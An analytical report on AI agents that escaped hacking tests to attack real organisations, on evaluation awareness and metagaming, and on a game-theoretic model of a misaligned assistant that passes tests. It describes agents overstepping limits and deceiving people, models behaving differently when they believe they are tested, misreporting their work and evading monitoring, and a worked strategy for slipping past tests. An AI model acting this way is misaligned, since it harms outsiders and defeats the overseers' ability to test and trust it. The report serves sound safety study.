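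Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained its research model to keep working on hard problems for a long time, and it allowed some agents far more computing power than its customers can use. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its proper target before it turned to the real company. If the test had ended before then, the testers would have concluded that the model stayed within bounds.

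Every agent that caused trouble could reach the internet. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, Anthropic and Meta left a connection open by mistake, and the AI Security Institute provided one on purpose so that agents could download tools. Anthropic did not tell its agents which computers were in bounds. The institute did not tell its agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

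Nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents in time. At both OpenAI and the institute, the alert that led to action came from general security monitoring, not from a system designed to follow the test. The institute then stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic had no alert and found its incidents by searching old records. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that inadequate monitoring was common to the cases, though their other causes differed: "You just don't test without monitoring." OpenAI's decision on 27 June shows that someone must also be willing to act on what monitoring finds.

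### How far to trust the count

No one has reported a death or an injury from any of these agent tests, and the organisations could repair most of the damage by changing passwords and rebuilding systems. Some small harms were irreversible. Stopping a test does not restore a deleted account or make copied data private again.

The absence of worse harm is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. There were seven, counting Meta's and each of Anthropic's separately. If each had independently carried a 35% chance of killing someone, there would have been about a 5% chance of no deaths. The true risk was surely far lower, because the agents were after test answers and mostly broke into computers that held data. That judgment is based on what the agents attacked, since seven incidents are too few to show it.

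Luck and alert bystanders also limited the damage. In the British case, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. The AI Security Institute admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Anthropic's research model stopped on its own but might easily have continued. When the company replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

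Estimates of how often such incidents happen depend heavily on which runs and which actions are counted. The institute found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12, while Anthropic's first search found breaches in 6 runs out of 141,006, or one in about 23,500. All the institute's agents had internet access, but Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had it, including many where the model may never have found a connection. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, whereas the institute included failed attempts. A developer therefore cannot use either figure to estimate how often an agent with an open connection will attack someone.

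The number of incidents is also uncertain, because the count depends on which developers have searched their records. Anthropic's first search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, missed the batch of records containing the January incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing, and had a model examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about Anthropic, provided the model was reliable, but not about developers who have not searched their records. Victims cannot be relied on to report what testers miss, because most of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed.

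A crash during road testing leaves a victim and usually brings the police, so a company can rarely keep it entirely secret, though it can misdescribe it, as Cruise did. By contrast, most of what the public knows about the agent tests comes from the organisations responsible for them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which matters because clearer instructions might have kept them within the test's limits.

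METR's investigation is the main outside check, but it had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Most of the warnings from May and June fell outside that period, as did the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's only payment to them was free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

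METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Governments may also force some disclosure. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents.

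### Badly designed tests or badly behaved systems

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, holds the people who set up the tests mostly responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while exploring what it could do.

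There is good evidence that the same models are much less dangerous in ordinary use than they were in the tests. The testers had instructed the agents to break into computers and had removed the filters that would normally have stopped them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked systems outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers use. Anthropic found that its commercial filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

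By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks the evidence suggests that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training. He notes that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes that nobody had authorised, although the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this. He concedes that the research is too new to show whether the problem is inevitable.

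The developers have moved towards his position. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, too, regards the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, fears it might be the last such warning people get.

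OpenAI's training records are the strongest support for this reading, because they show the behaviour developing before the July tests began. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their surroundings. Some earned rewards by doing so, which would have encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. A better-designed evaluation in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the model would still have had the habits it learned in training.

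The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. In a simulation, Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simulated version of the faulty hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But the differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem by training, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Hobbhahn's argument.

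Both readings can be right, because each incident needed a weak barrier and an agent that would keep looking for it, but they suggest different priorities. If the tests were mainly to blame, isolation and live monitoring should prevent most repeats, whereas if the systems were also to blame, better tests will protect outsiders only while the barriers hold. The Conversation, which publishes commentary by academics, argues that tests of this kind are high-risk operations in themselves, however safe their purpose. Anthropic's experience with its monitors supports that caution. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

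## How much a safe test can reveal

Keeping an agent away from real targets protects outsiders during the test. If the isolated test also shows how the agent will behave in the world, the developer can leave real-world testing until late and keep it small. Otherwise, isolation only delays the risk until the agent has more access.

An isolated test can mislead because an agent's behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being tested. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it later does with customers. If it mistakes the real world for a test, it may act without restraint because it expects nobody to get hurt. Researchers judge what an agent believes mainly from the reasoning it writes as it works, which is useful but imperfect evidence.

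### Recognising a test

A system can defeat a test without understanding anything. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner until it ended. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to remove fast breeders by checking breeding rates at particular times, and the organisms evolved to breed slowly only at those times. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples and argues that testers should now expect the same from AI systems, which can also reason about the test.

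In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published a study of models including OpenAI's o3. In one exercise, o3 had to grade a record of itself deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, and learned that it would not be released if this was discovered. According to Apollo Research, o3 sometimes answered honestly only because it correctly inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment. The Decoder reports that when the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert misbehaviour increased if they removed signs of test awareness and decreased if they added them. Part of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models thinking they were being tested.

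Nobody had trained o3 to look for tests. OpenAI traced the habit to the reinforcement learning that improved the model's general abilities, before any safety training. During part of that reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to call every test an alignment test.

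In March 2026, the company's researchers described a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will score or monitor its work even though the task gives it no such information. They worry that this reasoning could continue after the model stops writing it down. In an exercise that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the late stage of o3's capability training and its release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the test. In another exercise, where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

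### What the agent thinks the test is for

Six OpenAI models behaved less safely in a test than in real use, although these findings suggest that models will look safer in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour at similar moments in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, they remarked that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, and wrongly said so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

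The gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Models that thought they were supposed to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads) succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took a genuine warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the agents. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

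The study covers only six models from one company, and its test cases roughly match real ones. But it shows that an artificial test can make an agent look better or worse than it is. A developer who assumes that a test shows an agent at its best will treat every failure as serious, and will sometimes reject a good candidate for misunderstanding the exercise.

### Taking the real world for a test

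Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* describes how the models in Anthropic's first three incidents responded to evidence that their supposed simulation was connected to the real world. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but decided that it was in a simulation and published the software. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it had entered was real but carried on, and in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

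Only Mythos 5 clearly mistook the real world for a test. Opus 4.7 correctly believed the system was real but, at least in those two runs, wrongly believed it had permission to attack it. A developer can correct a mistake like Mythos 5's by giving the agent accurate information about its surroundings. That may not be enough for an agent that finds a reason to continue no matter what it learns. Anthropic later judged that its models had been reckless, which suggests that some of them were like this. Even if an agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that its target is real, it should hold back from an attack that would do serious harm.

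It is less clear what the agents in the AI Security Institute's July tests believed. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and put several other systems off limits. They did not explain how the agents could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause of the incident. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests* quotes Anthropic's promise to examine Claude's reasoning to learn how it understood the situation. The agent that edited its old posts to make them look harmless seems to have expected real readers, but an agent playing its part in a realistic exercise might do the same.

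More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but a model trained on many convincing simulations may learn that convincing surroundings are often simulated.

### A model of an agent that wants to pass

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to work out what a clean test record is worth. The players are a company and the coding assistant it has built. The company fears that the assistant will plant security holes in the code it writes. The assistant is either aligned or misaligned, and the company initially thinks these equally likely.

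The company runs 1,000 tests. It rejects the assistant if it sees a single harmful act, and otherwise releases it to do 10,000 jobs. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. In the simplest version, a misaligned one gets a payoff of 1 for each harmful act after release, and nothing for honest work or for being rejected.

A naive tester might assume that a misaligned assistant acts harmfully at random in 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing would then be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and a clean record would be almost conclusive. But a strategic assistant can choose how often to misbehave. Suppose that the tests look exactly like real jobs, so the assistant has to use the same probability of a harmful act, *p*, in both. Its expected payoff is

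(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*

The assistant's expected payoff is its chance of passing the test multiplied by the number of harmful acts it can expect to commit after release. If *p*, its chance of acting harmfully at each opportunity, is large, the company will almost certainly catch it. If *p* is tiny, the assistant gains little from being released. The payoff is highest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, commits about 10 harmful acts on average.

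The same calculation works for other numbers of tests.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes | Harmful acts in 10,000 jobs if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 909 |
| 100 | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 |

More tests barely improve the company's chance of catching a misaligned assistant, because the assistant responds by misbehaving less. A clean record reduces the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, and running ten times as many tests would barely change that figure. The company benefits from testing mainly because the assistant has to be nearly harmless to pass.

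The 37% depends on the assistant being indifferent to honest work. If each honest job after release is worth 0.01 to it, it does best by never misbehaving, because misbehaving would risk losing 10,000 such jobs. If each honest job is worth -0.01 to it, it misbehaves about 1% of the time and is almost certain to fail. Indifference is the worst case for the company, so this kind of testing limits the harm quite well when the tests are indistinguishable from real work.

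### Where the conclusion fails

If the assistant can always tell tests from real jobs, it can behave perfectly in every test and harmfully in all 10,000 jobs, so the company can learn nothing about the assistant's aims from a clean test record.

A more realistic assistant can sometimes tell tests from real jobs, and the outcome then depends on where the clues appear. Suppose it recognises 80% of the tests but never recognises a real job. It behaves well in the tests it recognises, so only the other 200 can reveal harmful behaviour. If it passes, it commits about 50 harmful acts instead of 10. The company can make up for this by running more tests.

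Clues that appear only in real use are a much bigger problem. Suppose one real job in a hundred contains something no tester could fake, such as a digital signature that only a genuine customer could produce. The assistant's best plan is to behave perfectly until it sees one. It passes every test and then commits about 100 harmful acts, and even a million tests would not change that result. Supporters of a ban on testing the most capable agents have this kind of patience in mind.

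The model also assumes that the company recognises every harmful act. In practice, a security hole can look like an honest mistake, and a strategic assistant would prefer such holes. A real company also can't reject a candidate after one failure, since aligned assistants make mistakes too, and it usually retrains the candidate and tests it again. The model gives the assistant no memory of earlier tasks, whereas the agents that found OpenAI's message board in July could share what they had learned. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simple version of the model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the company likes.

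It is unclear whether progress in AI will do more to help testers build realistic tests or to help agents see through them. So far, it may be helping the agents more. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models recognise tests more easily with each generation, from signs such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Models can recognise a test even when the simulation is based on real conversations, and an environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next.

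### Attacks on simulated targets

Simulations have still revealed a lot. The AI Security Institute ran one on GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It gave the model hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models made up the result of every action, as in Anthropic's simulation of the summer's incidents, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

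The institute counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software the target will install. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. All these attacks went beyond the exercise's limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

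Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. The institute then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in bounds, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden. These details help a developer more than the overall rate, because they show which instructions and replies need changing.

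The institute regards models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. A model that recognizes the simulation might attack more freely because nothing is real, or hold back because someone is watching. Comparing models in the same simulation only partly solves this, since a newer model may recognize it more often. But Astra's conduct should be taken seriously because it closely resembles what Mythos 5 did to real people in July. The institute based its method on past incidents and says that the problem of finding failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

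OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models the other way round. In more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and OpenAI called it the better aligned model. Both results can be right, because an ordinary coding task rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that a model's scores on everyday tasks don't support general conclusions about its alignment. That is fair, but the institute's figure doesn't show that Astra behaves worse in everyday work either. A developer who ran only one of the simulations would have chosen a different model depending on which it ran.

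### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to launch in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI found the fault before any customer used the model.

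OpenAI moved on to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI Security Institute had tested by the beginning of December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions public versions of the models in that test, which suggests that OpenAI has released the successor. If so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the company but did not force it to abandon that line of models.

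Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the decision prevented any harm. It could even have been a wrongful rejection, because Hsu and Arnesen later found that OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real work than in a test. But the company had good reason to be cautious after the summer's incidents, and a model that misreports its work makes any later fault harder to find.

### Measuring ability without the internet

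A safe test can provide strong evidence of a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute ran all the tests with the internet off, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

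It hardly matters whether the models knew this was a test, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might fail on purpose or the test might not bring out everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test can show only the minimum a system is capable of. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common kind. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

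Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in the real world. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the Zero Energy simulation was easier than a real target. No security team was responding to the attack, the models' safeguards were off, and the network was small, with no cloud services. A set-up error also let the models reach protected services from the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

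Barnett and Thiergart similarly think that a behavioural test may catch a system misbehaving when it seems to be unobserved, but that good behaviour is not robust evidence that the system is aligned. They conclude that developers should not rely on testing as their main safeguard. Their argument is strongest for systems capable enough to recognise a test. For less capable systems, repeated tests in varied conditions can still justify a modest increase in access.

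### Combining tests with observation

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three ways of collecting evidence about a model. One is to use fixed tests, which give every model the same tasks so that the company can compare generations and check whether a repair has worked. These tests cover only known risks, and models may learn to recognise the tests.

The company also monitors how models behave during training and in real work, including use by its own staff, but a developer may see a fault only after it has done harm. Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research group Transluce, found that in 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. At that rate, a developer who watches 150 sessions has, for each kind of fault, about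 a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A small pilot can therefore quickly reveal faults that are common and fairly mild, but it will probably miss one that appears once in a million sessions and does irreversible harm.

In adversarial audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for a model's failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. Some tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. RBC-Ukraine notes that an audit's findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and that they cannot show how often a problem occurs in real use.

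OpenAI considers fixed tests, auditors and observation during real use more convincing together than any one of them alone, which is reasonable as long as they fail for different reasons. An agent that recognises artificial situations could mislead both the fixed tests and the auditors, leaving only observation. Observation would fail too if the agent behaved well only when it thought someone was monitoring it. In March, OpenAI's researchers found little sign of such reasoning in ordinary work. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations, though they could count only what the models wrote down.

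Outsiders have begun to check how well these methods work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a wider project by Apollo Research's team at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the team will study both tests and internal use, it may learn whether the tests miss subversion that occurs in real work.

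## How well experts can judge an idea before it is tested

A developer who tests fewer candidates has to rely more on judging them in advance. The more often good candidates look bad, the more of them she will reject. Researchers have measured how well people predict success in AI research, on commercial websites and at scientific journals. These studies mostly cover ideas that somebody already thought worth pursuing, so they are weaker evidence about ideas that look foolish to nearly everyone.

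### Guessing which of two ideas will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers to guess which of two competing methods from a published paper had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The methods might be, for example, two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The 25 researchers were specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and five were assigned to each of five topics. They judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

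The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but this overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues identified the best experts by their results on the same pairs. The experts also hardly agreed with one another. Each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time on average, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

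With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as challenging. Both methods in a pair had been good enough for a published comparison, and someone who can't tell which of two such methods is better may still recognise a hopeless idea. In pairs where the more mathematical idea was the worse one, the experts often preferred it anyway, so how sophisticated an idea seems may make it look better or worse than it is.

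### The same ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. The researchers chose their topics but received their ideas at random, so they could not pick the most attractive ones. They spent 103 hours on average. Reviewers had scored the proposals beforehand, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a language model had written the idea.

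| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's proposals had a clear lead when reviewers judged only the written ideas, but lost it after the experiments were run. When scoring a proposal, some reviewers had assumed that its experiments would succeed. Once they could see the experiments, they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

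An idea's overall score before the work was done was a poor predictor of its score afterwards. The correlation between the two was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, even though the average scores for human ideas appeared stable. In this sample, a manager who kept only the best-rated proposals would have done little better than one who chose at random.

The sample is too small to show that such ratings are worthless. With 19 human ideas, the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.57, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any correlation. Si and colleagues also studied only ideas that a researcher could carry out within three months.

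### Language models as judges

A developer could ask a language model to do the screening. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained system was right for 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Without the training, the model scored about 52% on the full set. That score may reflect some skill, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in swapped order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. On ideas that nobody had published, the trained system was right for 21 of 33 pairs, which could be luck.

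Later studies also find a moderate ability to judge ideas before they are tested. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), the better of two models picked the stronger of two programs in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons, while a rule that favoured the more complex program was right in 50.8%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas, but it does not show how much they would help researchers draw up a shortlist. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people forecast 100 advances in AI better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when both used the same evidence.

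In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Language models proposed changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as one on identifying dog breeds from photographs. Five models then predicted the score that each of 269 changes would produce. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half of their variation with the actual outcomes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an *R*² of 0.13.

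If the values of ideas follow a bell curve, the idea that a model ranks highest will on average deliver a fraction

√(*R*²)

of the gain from the truly best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. That comes to 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. The loss could be larger where a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, as at Bing, because a bell curve has few such extremes.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Some underestimation is reasonable, because a forecaster who is unsure should predict closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would have predicted only about 1.0. Even a good judge will therefore usually expect an exceptional idea to be only moderately good.

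These results probably overstate how well a model would screen real proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, so the good and bad ideas differed more in quality than they would if all were meant to help. The models also saw the finished code for each change, and the three strongest did worse without it. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an *R*² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a developer with a new kind of candidate would not know how accurate its predictions would be.

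Running the candidates is still better than predicting their scores when it is safe to run them. *MLE-World* (2026) compared ways of choosing among four candidate programs. Choosing by real validation scores gave a final result of 19.8, 2.65 points higher than choosing by predicted scores.

### How often good ideas work online

Large websites have much longer records, because they test thousands of changes a year on randomly chosen users. Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft (2012) reported that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that another third made no difference and the rest did harm. The success rate is lower for products that engineers have already spent years improving. Slides by Kohavi (2022) give 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix,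 and 8% for Airbnb's search.

Some of these successes are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Tests of the usual size detect 80 of those, but they also show a spurious improvement for 2.5% of the other 900, or about 22 ideas. About 22 of the company's 102 apparent successes are therefore false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) use this reasoning in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* to warn against trusting surprising results from small tests. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 website experiments and found a similar rate, estimating that 18% to 25% of the results that passed the usual statistical threshold were false.

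The low success rates measure only how often a team was right when it liked an idea, so they don't prove that experts can't judge ideas, though they are often taken as proof. If one in a hundred randomly chosen ideas would work, a team that succeeds 10% of the time has excellent judgement. To measure how often it wrongly rejects ideas, a company would have to test a random sample of those it had turned down and count the successes.

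Managers at Bing misjudged the most profitable idea in its history. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested changing how ad headlines were displayed. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes the change as giving ads longer titles. Managers had hundreds of other proposals and gave this one a low priority. It waited more than six months, until an engineer noticed that it would take only a few days to build and tested it. Within hours, revenue rose so much that an automatic alert warned of a probable error. The change had in fact increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

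The managers had failed to see that the idea was exceptional, though nobody had called it foolish or dangerous. We would expect this mistake from judges who underestimate large effects. Experts have also overestimated ideas. Microsoft spent more than $25 million showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's results, and gained almost nothing.

### Papers that journals turned down

Scientific journals record what they reject, and researchers can often find out what happened to it. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, using later citations as a measure of value. The journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

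This sounds damning, but the journals rejected nearly everything. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) gives the total as 946 of the 1,008. Of the manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, about 92% had met with a rejection from these journals. If the editors had chosen by lot, the chance of their missing all 14 would have been

0.92^14

or roughly a third. Even if they had been twice as likely to accept one of the top papers as any other, they would have missed all of them about one time in ten. The result is good evidence that the editors were not reliably finding the best papers, but it cannot distinguish a moderate ability from none.

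The editors and reviewers had some ability to judge manuscripts lower down the scale. Siler and colleagues found that manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations, and that those the editors rejected without sending to reviewers received fewer than those they sent. A study of many journals, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, found that rejected papers later received on average only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Because the comparison is within the same journal, publication in a less prestigious journal can't explain the gap.

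Citations are also an imperfect test of these decisions. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, points out that the BMJ, one of the three journals, selects papers for their effect on medical practice and breadth of interest. As the journal's executive editor, she had a reason to defend it, but the point is sound. An editor who sends a good laboratory study to a specialist journal has not misjudged it. Similarly, a developer may turn down a capable system because it doesn't suit her product.

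Authors rarely send their oddest ideas to a leading journal. Microsoft's engineers tested changes they believed in, and Wen and colleagues drew their pairs from published work. The ideas that looked most foolish had therefore dropped out before most of these researchers collected their data.

### The long doubt about neural networks

People who defend ideas that look foolish often cite neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not perform some elementary tasks, and they doubted that adding layers would help much. Many researchers turned to other methods. Interest revived in the 1980s, when better training methods spread, then faded again. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared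 with 26.2% for the runner-up. Nearly all leading AI systems now use neural networks.

The doubters were wrong about the long run, but Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct. The computers of 1969 could not have trained anything like the network of 2012, so a fair test at the time would probably have failed. Researchers kept testing neural networks for decades, often with disappointing results. The case therefore better supports retrying an idea when conditions change than testing every idea once.

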